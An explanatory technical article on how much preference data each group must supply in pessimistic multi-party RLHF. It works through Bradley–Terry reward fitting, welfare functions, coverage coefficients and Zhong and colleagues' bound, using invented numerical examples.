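# How much preference data each group must supply in pessimistic multi-party RLHF

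## What does it mean to learn one policy from several groups' recorded preferences?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a statistical model estimates from their choices how good any answer is, and further training moves the language model towards answers with high estimates. Most versions of the method treat the people who do the comparing as interchangeable. Multi-party RLHF instead estimates a separate scale of quality for each person or group, then looks for a single policy, or way of answering, that serves them all. Some groups supply much less data than others, so pessimistic methods score each candidate policy on the least favourable estimates that the data still allow. The theory behind these methods bounds how much worse the chosen policy can be because a group supplied too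 little data.

The problem arises because one model often serves a very mixed public. In July 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced that it had more than 1 billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). Developers still use human comparisons to build such models. In the document it published with Claude Opus 5 in 2026, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the tasks that paid workers do to improve its models.

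### From comparisons to a policy

RLHF usually starts from a model that can already predict text and imitate good sample answers. The next step uses a preference dataset, which is a list of records that each contain a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's reactions to many language models. One model answered "Jacob Zuma" when asked who the South African president is. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the person preferred that answer.

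The label carries no score. To get scores, developers assume that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the Bradley–Terry model links rewards to choices:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_0 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_0))}}$$

Suppose the Ramaphosa answer has a reward of 1.5 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1})$, about 0.73, that a person picks Ramaphosa. A difference of 3 would raise this to 0.95, and a difference of 0 would make both answers equally likely. Because the probability depends only on the difference, rewards of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 0.73. No number of comparisons can therefore determine the zero point of the scale, which causes difficulty only when there are several groups.

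To fit a reward model, the developer chooses the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable under the formula. If 73 people in 100 prefer one response to another, the fitted difference between the two rewards is about 1. People can't compare every possible response, so the reward model also has to generalise. Theorists usually assume that the reward is linear. A pretrained model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, the features $\phi(x,y)$, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, $\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$. As Liu and colleagues point out, estimating the weights $\theta$ is then a logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features.

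The last step trains the policy, the rule by which the language model chooses a response to each prompt. A policy can be deterministic, always giving the same response to the same prompt, or randomised, drawing from several. The developer trains it to achieve a high average reward, normally with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The penalty is used because the reward model is only an estimate, and optimising a policy hard against it tends to produce responses whose reward is overestimated.

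Developers often use offline data, which they collect before training and do not add to during it. Human comparisons are slow and expensive to buy. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert estimates that a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 and describes deliveries spread over about six weeks. A team that discovers a gap in the data late may be unable to fill it.

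### Several parties, one policy

In *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024) study how to learn a single policy from the preferences of $M$ parties. A party may be one person or a group whose members each contribute some of the labels. Every comparison carries the index $m$ of its party, so the dataset splits into $M$ smaller ones. Each party has its own reward function $R_m$, and the Bradley–Terry model holds within each party.

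The party label makes this possible, because a model can match the overall average while being wrong about every group. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an invented example in which two groups of equal size choose an option with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. A model predicts 0.2 for the first group and 0.8 for the second. The true and predicted averages are both 0.5, so the model matches the population average exactly but is wrong about both groups.

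Party labels do not remove disagreement within a party. If a group's members split 60 to 40 over two responses, the fitted reward difference is about 0.4, the same as if every member were nearly indifferent. The way people are divided into parties therefore determines which disagreements the method can detect.

An alternative is to give each group its own policy. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) study both separate and shared policies in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*. With personalisation, each person or cluster of similar people gets a separate reward model and a policy trained on it. With aggregation, the separate rewards are combined to train one shared policy. In both cases, one person's comparisons may be too few to train an accurate reward model.

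When each group has its own policy, a badly estimated reward worsens only that group's answers, whereas with one shared policy, an error about a small group can change the answer everyone receives. Separate policies also avoid any need for compromise, but they don't help when the output is shared, such as a default reply to a user the system knows nothing about.

### Turning many values into one number

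Let $V_m(\pi)$ be party $m$'s value for policy $\pi$: the average reward $R_m$ of the responses that the policy gives, taken over the prompts it is likely to meet. Each policy then yields a list of $M$ values, and a welfare function turns the list into one number. Zhong and colleagues concentrate on three such functions:

- utilitarian welfare, the average $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m V_m(\pi)$;
- Nash welfare, the geometric mean $\left(\prod_m V_m(\pi)\right)^{1/M}$;
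- egalitarian welfare, the minimum $\min_m V_m(\pi)$.

The choice between them can settle which policy wins. Take three parties and three candidate policies with these invented values:

| Policy | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 | Utilitarian | Nash | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 9 | 9 | 1 | **6.33** | 4.33 | 1 |
| II | 7 | 6 | 3 | 5.33 | **5.01** | 3 |
| III | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | **4** |

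For policy II the average is 16/3, the geometric mean is the cube root of 7 × 6 × 3 = 126, and the minimum is 3. Policy I has the highest utilitarian welfare, because the large gains of parties 1 and 2 outweigh party 3's poor result. Policy III has the highest egalitarian welfare. Policy II has the highest Nash welfare, which depends on proportional changes, because tripling party 3's value from 1 to 3 outweighs the cuts from 9 to 7 and from 9 to 6.

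The Nash ranking of policies depends on where zero is set, which preference data can't determine. If we add 10 to every value in the table, each party's label probabilities under the Bradley–Terry model stay the same, but the Nash scores of policies I and II become 15.8 and 15.2, so policy I now wins. Zhong and colleagues set the zero point by assumption, adding the same constant to every reward to keep all values positive, and they acknowledge that another constant may lead to another best policy. Such constants don't affect the utilitarian ranking, but they can change the egalitarian ranking unless every party receives the same one. Some of the information a welfare function needs must therefore come from outside the preference data, however much data there is.

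The three functions, as defined here, also give each party equal weight, so a group that makes up 2% of the population counts as much as one that makes up 60%. Zhong and colleagues call this a normative choice and note that other weights are possible.

### A compromise that pooled data can hide

A toy example from the revised version of the same paper shows why one might keep the parties' rewards separate. Half the population ranks three responses A over B over C, with rewards of 1, 1/2 and 0. The other half has the reverse ranking, so its rewards for A, B and C are 0, 1/2 and 1.

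Suppose a developer pools all the comparisons and discards the party labels. People in one half choose A over C with probability 0.73 and people in the other half with probability 0.27, which averages to 0.5. The probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38 for A over B and for B over C, which also average to 0.5. A single reward fitted to this pool therefore gives A, B and C the same score, and collecting more comparisons would not change that.

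If the developer keeps the labels, it can fit a separate reward function for each half. The responses' values to the two halves are then (1, 0) for A, (1/2, 1/2) for B and (0, 1) for C. Nash and egalitarian welfare are both 1/2 for B and 0 for A and C, so B, the compromise, ranks highest on both. The three responses still tie on utilitarian welfare because each averages 1/2.

B stands out only among deterministic policies, the class to which Zhong and colleagues restrict their reward-based results. A policy that tosses a coin between A and C also gives each half of the population an expected value of 1/2, so it ties with B under all three welfare functions. So does a policy that picks uniformly among all three responses, which is a natural outcome of a pooled reward that rates them equally. One may well prefer B to the coin toss because B never gives anyone their worst response, but these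 welfare functions depend only on expected values, so that certainty doesn't raise B's score.

The perfect tie also requires B to be exactly halfway. In the first version of the paper, the compromise had a reward of $1-\epsilon$ for both halves. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the Bradley–Terry model implies that the compromise beats either extreme in about 59% of pooled comparisons, so the pooled reward would rank it first without any labels.

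Groups that supply unequal amounts of data cause trouble more reliably. If the people who favour A supply three quarters of the comparisons, A beats C in 62% of the pool, the fitted reward ranks A highest, and everyone else gets the response they value at 0. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single reward fitted to everyone acts as a hidden voting rule. In a pool without labels, each comparison counts as a vote.

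### Few comparisons and missing responses

Learning separate rewards has a drawback: once the developer splits the data by party, a small group's reward depends largely on that group's own comparisons. These comparisons can be inadequate in two ways, which require different remedies.

The group may supply few comparisons. For example, if its members prefer C to A with probability 0.73, the true reward difference is 1. After 25 comparisons, the standard error of the estimated difference is about 0.45, so the data are hard to distinguish from indifference. After 2,500 comparisons, the standard error is about 0.045. More data of the same kind fix this shortage, but halving the error takes four times as many comparisons.

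Or the comparisons may leave out the responses that the group would like best. If the same group has labelled 10,000 comparisons between A and B but has never seen C, the developer knows the group's reward difference between A and B almost exactly but knows nothing about C, which the group might love or detest. Another 10,000 comparisons between A and B would not help with C. Lambert notes that, in preference data generally, the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown and is not necessarily good.

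Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compare this to offering an apple or a banana to someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit. In their more realistic example, a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that affirms their faith, and others would like a secular one. If the model that drafts the candidate replies almost never writes the religious version, the dataset will rarely include the comparison needed to learn who prefers it.

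Their measurements suggest that such gaps are common. They surveyed 15,000 people in five countries. In every country, a substantial share preferred replies expressing traditional values or survival values, the World Values Survey literature's term for an emphasis on economic and physical security. They then drew sets of four replies to everyday prompts from each of 21 language models. Averaged across the models, only 15% of the sets contained any replies with traditional values, and 30% contained any with survival values. Another language model classified the replies and agreed with hand-made labels in 80–91% of test cases. Such errors could shift the percentages noticeably but are unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

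Having many annotators does not prevent this. If a thousand religious users see only secular replies, their labels will show only which secular replies they prefer. Common practice may make the problem worse. Lambert reports that developers prefer to collect comparisons on outputs from the model they are training or a closely related model, so annotators will rarely see the kinds of responses that the model rarely writes.

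These cases lack *coverage*. A party's data cover a policy well when the comparisons are enough to estimate accurately how much that party values the responses the policy would give. Coverage depends on both the policy and the party. The 10,000 comparisons between A and B are ample for choosing between a policy that answers A and one that answers B, but they provide little information about a policy that answers C. One group's data may also cover a policy well while another's cover it poorly.

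When the reward is linear, the data can cover a response that does not appear in it. If a group has compared religious with secular replies on many other prompts, the developer can estimate the weight that the group puts on religious content and apply it to a reply that nobody in the group has read. Coverage depends on whether the compared responses differ in the features that affect the policy's value. Theorists measure this with a coverage coefficient for each party, which enters the error bounds separately from the number of comparisons.

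## How does pessimism reduce the data needed when there is only one group?

Suppose a developer has comparisons from one group and must choose among three responses to a prompt. The developer estimates each response's reward relative to a standard reply, whose reward counts as 0, and adds an error bar for how far off the estimate could be. In this invented example, annotators compared A and B with the standard reply many times but C only a few times:

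| Response | True reward | Estimate | Error bar | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.9 | ±0.2 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | ±0.2 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 1.3 | ±1.5 | −0.2 |

C has the highest estimate. A developer who picks it loses 0.9, because C is really worth 0.1 and A is worth 1.0. A pessimistic developer compares the lower bounds instead, picks A and loses nothing.

If every error bar contains the true reward, the two rules also guarantee different limits on the loss. When the developer picks the highest estimate, the loss can be as large as the best response's error bar plus that of the response picked, here 0.2 + 1.5 = 1.7. Any response might have the highest estimate, so a guarantee made in advance has to allow for the widest error bar. The pessimistic rule picks a response whose lower bound is at least as high as A's, and A's lower bound is at most 0.4 (twice its error bar)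 below A's true reward. The loss therefore can't exceed 0.4, however wide C's error bar is.

Choosing by lower bounds saves data because only the best response needs to be estimated accurately. To guarantee a loss of about 0.4 when choosing by the highest estimate, the developer would have to shrink C's error bar from 1.5 to 0.2. Error bars shrink with the square root of the number of comparisons, so C would need about 56 times as many, and other rarely seen responses would need more data too.

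The problem grows with the number of rarely seen responses. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) explains why for learners that observe noisy scores. Suppose 100 poor responses are worth 0 and have one score each, while one good response is worth 1 and has 10,000 scores, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 100 poor responses' estimates averages about 2.5, so a poor response almost always has the highest estimate overall. If the developer first subtracts four standard errors from each estimate, a poor response comes out highest in fewer than one in 10,000 datasets.

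Jin and colleagues call this kind of error *spurious correlation*, because the choice of response and the estimates depend on the same noise. They distinguish it from *intrinsic uncertainty*, the error on the best policy. Pessimism removes spurious correlation from the bound, but they prove that no method can remove intrinsic uncertainty.

Pessimism can therefore do worse than picking the highest estimate when the best response is the one with little data. If C had really been worth 1.3, the pessimistic developer would still have picked A and lost 0.3. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) cites an earlier result that, in simple problems of this kind, picking the highest estimate has as good a worst-case guarantee over all possible datasets as pessimism does. Those worst cases include datasets that barely contain the best option, where no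 rule does well. Pessimism has the advantage when the data cover the best option.

### The bound for linear rewards

A language model can write far too many responses for the developer to estimate a separate error bar for each. If the reward is linear, $\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$, the developer estimates only the $d$ weights in $\theta$ and can use the uncertainty about them to compute an error bar for every policy. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyzes this case for comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model.

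Their method first fits weights $\hat\theta$ to the $n$ comparisons by maximum likelihood, using the logistic regression described earlier. It then forms a confidence set of all weights $\theta$ whose predictions are close to those of $\hat\theta$. This means that the root-mean-square gap between the reward differences predicted by $\theta$ and $\hat\theta$, taken over the $n$ comparisons, is at most the confidence radius $\Gamma$. The method scores each policy by its lowest value over the confidence set and chooses the policy with the highest score.

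With probability at least $1-\delta$, the set contains the true weights if

$$\Gamma = c\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}$$

where $c$ is a fixed constant. The radius is therefore of order $\sqrt{d/n}$: more weights make it larger and more comparisons make it smaller. The number $\gamma$ gets smaller as the range of possible rewards widens, because labels carry less information about large differences. At a reward difference of 5, people pick the better response 99.3% of the time, and at 6 they do so 99.8% of the time, so it takes many labels to tell the two apart.

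The radius limits the typical error on the recorded comparisons, but the developer needs to know the error on the target policy $\pi^*$. The coverage coefficient converts one into the other:

$$C = \left\lVert \Sigma^{-1/2}\left(\bar\phi(\pi^*) - v\right)\right\rVert$$

Here $\bar\phi(\pi^*)$ is the average of the features of the target policy's responses, $v$ is the feature vector of a reference, and $\Sigma$ is the data covariance. The coefficient is the largest factor by which the error on the target policy can exceed the typical error on the recorded comparisons. Zhu and colleagues then prove that

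$$\text{suboptimality} \le 2\,\Gamma\, C$$

The proof follows the argument for A, B and C. When the confidence set contains the true weights, the chosen policy's true value is at least its pessimistic score, which is at least the target policy's pessimistic score. The target's pessimistic score is at most $2\Gamma C$ below its true value, so the loss is at most $2\Gamma C$. The factor of 2 is needed because the true weights and the least favourable weights can lie on opposite sides of the estimate. The number of comparisons needed for a loss of at most $\epsilon$ therefore grows as $dC^2/\epsilon^2$, so doubling the coverage coefficient $C$ quadruples it.

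### Computing the coverage coefficient

For any direction in feature space, the data covariance $\Sigma$ gives the average squared difference between the two responses in a comparison along that direction. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ makes the coefficient large when the target policy differs from the reference along a direction in which the compared responses rarely differ.

Suppose each reply has two features, its amount of detail and its religious content. In 9,900 of 10,000 comparisons, the two replies differ only by one unit of detail, and in the other 100 they differ only by one unit of religious content. The covariance matrix is then diagonal, with entries 0.99 and 0.01. The table gives the coefficient for four possible target policies, and its last column is the coefficient times $\sqrt{d/n}$, leaving out the constants.

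| Target policy's change from the reference | Coverage coefficient | Error scale |
|---|---|---|
| One more unit of detail | 1/√0.99 ≈ 1.0 | 0.014 |
| One more unit of religious content | 1/√0.01 = 10 | 0.14 |
| One more unit of both | √(1/0.99 + 1/0.01) ≈ 10 | 0.14 |
| A tenth of a unit more religious content | 0.1/√0.01 = 1.0 | 0.014 |

The error scale of 0.14 equals $\sqrt{2/100}$, which is what it would be without the 9,900 comparisons about detail. Doubling the dataset in the same proportions leaves the coefficient at 10, because $\Sigma$ is an average. Only the radius shrinks, which cuts the error by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. Splitting the original 10,000 comparisons evenly between the two features would lower the coefficient for religious content to 1.4 and cut the error about sevenfold. The last row shows that the coefficient also depends on how far the target policy moves, so a small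 change in a poorly measured feature can be as safe as a large change in a well-measured one.

A feature can vary in every comparison and still have poor coverage. Suppose the more religious reply is also one unit more detailed in 9,900 comparisons and one unit less detailed in the other 100. The labels then hardly separate a liking for religion from a liking for detail, so the coefficient is about 5 for a policy that adds religious content alone. The coefficient is about 1 for a policy that adds both together.

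The reference $v$ appears because comparisons determine only differences in reward. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The responses differ only in the second feature, so comparing them leaves the weight on the first unknown. Without a reference, the coefficient for the first response is infinite, even though the unknown weight adds the same amount to both rewards and can't affect which response is better. If $v$ is the second response's feature vector, subtracting it from the first's leaves (0, 1), and the coefficient is 1.

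For any fixed weights, subtracting $v$ changes every policy's value by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. But it changes the pessimistic penalty, which then reflects uncertainty about a policy's advantage over the reference $v$. Zhu and colleagues suggest setting $v$ to the most common feature vector in the data. For a language model, $v$ could be the starting model's average features, so that a policy identical to the starting model has no penalty.

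### Where the plain estimate fails

Zhu and colleagues also construct a problem in which choosing the highest estimate fails however many comparisons the developer collects. It has four responses. The true weights on their two relevant features are −1 and 0.1:

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

All but one of the $n$ comparisons are between responses 1 and 2, and the other is between 2 and 3. Response 2 wins that comparison with probability 0.27, even though it is worse than response 3. When that happens, the fitted weight on the first feature is positive, so response 1 or 2 has the highest estimate and the developer loses at least 1. More comparisons between 1 and 2 don't correct the error, so the expected loss stays above 0.1 as $n$ grows.

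Response 4, the best one, appears in no comparison. The data still cover it because it differs from response 3 only in the second feature, as response 1 does from response 2. With response 3 as the reference, response 4 has a coverage coefficient close to 1. The coefficients of responses 1 and 2 are about $\sqrt{n}$, so their penalties never shrink. As long as the confidence set contains the true weights, their pessimistic scores can't exceed their true rewards of −0.9 and −1. The pessimistic score of response 4 rises towards 0.1. Until it passes 0, the developer picks response 3 and loses only 0.1.

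The construction is somewhat artificial because it includes only one comparison between 2 and 3, however large the dataset grows. If such comparisons made up a fixed share of the data, the plain estimate would eventually become accurate too. But a language model can always produce kinds of responses that the dataset contains only once or twice, so a similar error is possible at any dataset size.

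Zhu and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can avoid the dependence on the coverage coefficient. For any method, some problem with a coverage coefficient of at most $\Lambda$ leads to a loss of at least a constant times $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$, provided that $n$ is large enough. Their proof uses many prompts with three responses each. Either of two responses may be the best, but only a share $2/\Lambda^2$ of the comparisons involve the response whose reward is in doubt. With $\Lambda = 10$, that is 2% of the data. If the possible difference in reward is small enough, those few labels aren't enough to tell which response is better, so every method picks wrongly on a fraction of the prompts.

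This lower bound matches the upper bound in its dependence on $d$, $n$ and coverage, so with one group the need for coverage is not an artefact of the proof. The lower bound applies to the hardest problems with a given coverage coefficient, so the loss on a particular dataset may be much smaller.

### Covering one policy or all of them

Pessimism requires only *single-policy coverage*, meaning that the data must cover the target policy. A method that simply picks the policy with the highest estimated value usually needs *all-policy coverage*, meaning that the data must cover every candidate, because it might choose any policy whose value it overestimates. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) describes all-policy coverage as a typical requirement of algorithms with no built-in protection against overestimation. In the example with detail and religious content, a target policy that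 only adds detail has a coefficient of about 1. If the candidates also include policies that add religious content, the largest coefficient among them is 10.

All-policy coverage is infeasible for language models. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* that it would require data spread over the whole space of prompts and responses, which grows exponentially with response length.

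The developer doesn't need to know the target policy in advance. Zhu and colleagues note that their bound also holds when any other policy replaces the target. Suppose $\Gamma$ is 0.05, the target policy has a value of 1.0 and a coefficient of 10, and a second policy has a value of 0.9 and a coefficient of 1. The bound for the target guarantees a value of only $1.0 - 2 \times 0.05 \times 10 = 0$, but the bound for the second policy guarantees $0.9 - 2 \times 0.05 \times 1 = 0.8$. Where data on the ideal policy are poor, pessimism still guarantees a result close to the best policy that the data cover well. The coverage condition is harder to meet with several groups, because each group's data must cover the shared target policy.

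### Pessimistic reward models in practice

Exact confidence sets are impractical for large neural networks, so developers normally approximate them with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The size of the penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate this divergence, divide each response's probability under the new policy by its probability under the starting model, take the logarithm, and average over the responses that the new policy gives.

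Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, instead make the reward model itself pessimistic. They start from an ordinary reward model, sample a batch of responses to each prompt (between 16 and 128 in their tests) and take the one with the highest reward. They then adjust the model to lower that response's reward relative to a reference response while still predicting the recorded preferences. Repeating this reduces high rewards that the preference data do not support. Like Zhu and colleagues, they prove a guarantee relative to policies that the data cover.

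They tested the method on a summarisation task with a policy and reward model of about 1 billion parameters each. Another language model judged how often the trained policy's summaries beat human ones:

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without the KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward model collapsed, while training on the pessimistic one gave the best result in the table. That result was only 0.6 percentage points better than ordinary training with the penalty. The experiment shows that a pessimistic reward can replace the KL penalty on this task, but gives little evidence that it produces better summaries. Combining the pessimistic reward with the penalty made the results worse, which Xu and colleagues attribute to excessive caution.

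*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses a simpler approximation that subtracts a penalty from the reward for unfamiliar responses. A second network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and a response is treated as unfamiliar when the prediction error is large. The method then selects the response with the highest reward after the penalty.

Caution during offline training can also cause problems later. In *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on fixed preference data with KL penalties of different strengths, then continued training it online. Each increase in the penalty led to more exploitation of errors in the reward model, although theory had led the researchers to expect less. The finding doesn't contradict the offline bounds, because the experiment used a KL penalty rather than confidence sets, but it suggests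 that those bounds may be a poor guide when more training follows.

### When the KL penalty makes explicit pessimism unnecessary

In October 2025, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, proved that a developer who uses a KL penalty can optimise the plain estimate without any lower bounds. They count the penalty as part of the objective, so the aim is to maximise average reward minus $1/\eta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model $\pi_0$. A larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. For any reward function $f$, the best policy then has the form

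$$\pi_f(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta f(x,y)}$$

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this policy can make a response at most $e^{\eta}$ times as likely as under the starting model. At $\eta = 1$, a response that the starting model writes once in a million can appear at most 2.7 times in a million, however badly the reward model overestimates it. This keeps a response with one lucky estimate from taking over the policy, as C did in the first example.

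The result still requires the data to cover the starting model, meaning that no pair of responses is much rarer in the dataset than in the starting model's own output. If annotators compare pairs sampled from the starting model, the coverage coefficient is 1. The number of comparisons needed also includes a factor of $e^{2\eta+1}$, which is about 20 at $\eta = 1$ but 1.3 billion at $\eta = 10$. However, that number grows only as $1/\epsilon$ instead of $1/\epsilon^2$.

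Explicit pessimism can remove the exponential factor. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, study a simpler setting with noisy scores and a finite list of $S$ prompts and $A$ responses. They measure coverage by a density ratio $C^{\pi^*}$, the largest factor by which the target policy makes any response more likely than the starting model does. Their pessimistic method has an error of order $\eta S A C^{\pi^*}/n$ when the penalty is strong, and the slower rate $\sqrt{SAC^{\pi^*}/n}$ when it is weak. They prove that no method can improve on either rate by more than logarithmic factors. The ratio can be far smaller than an exponential in $\eta$. For example, if the starting model gives each prompt's best response at least 10% of the time, $C^{\pi^*}$ is at most 10.

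*Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) reports that adding pessimism also keeps the fast rate and removes an exponential factor in tasks with several successive decisions. Liu shows that the plain estimate can fail on data where the pessimistic method succeeds, so its weakness is not just a loose bound. When the penalty is weak and the data contain many rarely seen options, the plain estimate can lose a constant fraction of the achievable value despite good coverage of the target policy.

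The protection also depends on how the developer applies the penalty. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, keeps it close to the starting model only on responses in the dataset. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) shows that the KL divergence can then grow without limit if the data leave out part of the response space.

Older measurements suggest that density ratios can be very large. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, cite a 2022 study by Bai and colleagues in which the average ratio between the trained and starting models exceeded $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion. They also measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two of Google's Gemma models, one of which supplied the responses for training the other. Under Wu and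 colleagues' assumptions, a policy can reach a ratio of $e^{25}$ only if $\eta$ is at least 25, which makes the exponential factor in their data requirement at least $10^{22}$.

These figures come from early models, so they show that coverage can fail in practice but not how often it fails today. A density ratio can exaggerate the shortage of data because it multiplies small changes over a long response. If a policy makes each token, or piece of a word, 10% more likely, the ratio reaches $e^{25}$ after about 260 tokens. With a linear reward, the coverage coefficient depends only on the change in average features, which may still be small.

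## What does the guarantee for several groups say, and how is it proved?

With one group, a pessimistic method loses at most twice the confidence radius times the coverage coefficient. Zhong and colleagues extend this result to $M$ parties that share a policy. In the revised version of their paper, they prove that, with high probability,

$$W(\pi^*) - W(\hat\pi) \le c\,C^*\,\Gamma$$

Here $W$ is true welfare, $\hat\pi$ is the policy the method chooses and $c$ is a constant. Each party has a coverage coefficient $C_m$, and the worst-party coverage $C^*$ is the largest of them. A bound of this form holds for utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian welfare.

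The proof first uses a statistical argument to show that every party's confidence set contains that party's true reward weights. This step requires nearly all of the assumptions. A few lines of algebra then turn this result into an upper bound on lost welfare.

### How the method scores a policy

The method has four steps:

1. Fit the reward weights of all $M$ parties together, choosing the weights that make the whole collection of recorded choices most probable.
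2. Form a confidence set of radius $\Gamma$ around each party's estimate $\hat\theta_m$, measured on that party's own comparisons.
3. Score each deterministic policy by the lowest welfare that any combination of weights from the $M$ sets would give it.
4. Choose the policy with the highest score.

Step 3 looks like a search through every combination of weights, but it splits into $M$ small problems. None of the three welfare functions falls when a party's value rises, so the worst combination gives each party its own lowest value:

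$$\underline{V}_m(\pi) = \hat V_m(\pi) - \Gamma\,\lVert \Sigma_m^{-1/2}\bar\phi(\pi)\rVert$$

Here $\hat V_m(\pi)$ is the estimated value, $\bar\phi(\pi)$ is again the policy's average features, and the subtracted term is an error bar. For the target policy, the norm in the error bar is the coverage coefficient $C_m$. The score is quite cautious because it allows for every party's estimate being too high at once.

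In this invented example, three parties each have a radius of 0.1, and the developer must choose between policies P and Q. The data cover parties 1 and 2 well and party 3 badly.

| Policy | Party | True value | Estimate | Norm | Error bar | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 2 | ±0.2 | 3.9 |
| P | 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2 | ±0.2 | 3.8 |
| P | 3 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 10 | ±1.0 | 2.8 |
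| Q | 1 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 2 | ±0.2 | 4.4 |
| Q | 2 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 2 | ±0.2 | 4.2 |
| Q | 3 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 4 | ±0.4 | 2.2 |

Under utilitarian welfare, P scores 3.5 (the average of 3.9, 3.8 and 2.8) and Q scores 3.6, so the method chooses Q. The true averages are 4.0 for P and 3.8 for Q, so choosing Q loses 0.2.

The loss of 0.2 hides a much larger loss for party 3, which drops from 4.0 to 2.4 under Q, while parties 1 and 2 each gain 0.5. The method avoided P because party 3's data contained little information about P, although party 3 would have liked it far better. Caution about a poorly measured group can therefore hurt that group. P would have scored higher than Q on the plain estimates, and also on pessimistic scores based on Nash welfare (3.46 against 3.44) or egalitarian welfare (2.8 against 2.2).

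### What the method assumes

As in the single-group result, rewards are linear in known features. Zhu and colleagues note that reward training for their example, OpenAI's InstructGPT, could also adjust the features, but the theory treats the features as fixed and covers only their weights.

The parties also have a shared representation. Each party's $d$ weights are a combination of the same $r$ unknown directions in feature space:

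$$\theta_m = U\alpha_m$$

The $d \times r$ matrix $U$ contains the shared directions, and the $r$ numbers in $\alpha_m$ are party $m$'s weights on them. With 1,000 features and $r = 3$, the directions might correspond to detail, warmth and religious content. Parties could then disagree only about how much each quality matters and whether it counts for or against a response. The developer chooses $r$, and the joint fit estimates $U$ and every $\alpha_m$. The theorem concerns the best fit, which an optimiser may fail to find because the problem multiplies two unknowns together and so, unlike ordinary logistic regression, is not convex.

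The guarantee also assumes diversity, meaning that the parties' weights spread over all $r$ directions. This rules out, for example, a case where 99 of 100 parties care only about detail and warmth and the last one also cares about religious content. The developer would then learn about the religious direction from only one party, even though the direction is formally shared.

Zhong and colleagues' most demanding assumption is that every party's comparisons come from the same well-conditioned distribution of prompts and response pairs. "Well-conditioned" means that the compared responses differ by a reasonable amount, on average, along every direction in feature space. In matrix terms, all parties have the same expected data covariance $\Sigma_*$, and its eigenvalues (the average squared differences along its main directions) lie between two positive constants.

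A common design, in which all parties' comparisons vary in the same ways, makes it possible to combine their evidence. A party's labels can reveal an error in the estimate of a shared direction only if that party's comparisons vary along that direction. Under a common design, an error that would harm one party's predictions is also visible in the data of other parties that care about the direction.

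But a well-conditioned design also limits the coverage coefficient of every policy. If no feature vector is longer than 1 and the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_*$ is 0.01, no policy's coefficient under $\Sigma_*$ can exceed $1/\sqrt{0.01} = 10$. The plain estimate would then have a guarantee even without pessimism, with 10 in place of the target policy's coefficient. Pessimism still helps if the target's coefficient is much smaller than 10.

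The developer must also know which party made each comparison, and in the basic theorem each party supplies the same number of comparisons, $n$. The model does not include errors in the party labels, so a comparison filed under the wrong party counts as evidence about that party's rewards.

The constant $C_0$ that Zhong and colleagues add to every reward must be large enough to keep all rewards positive. If feature vectors have length at most $L$ and weight vectors have length at most $B$, then $\theta_m^\top\phi$ lies between $-BL$ and $BL$, so $C_0$ must be greater than $BL$.

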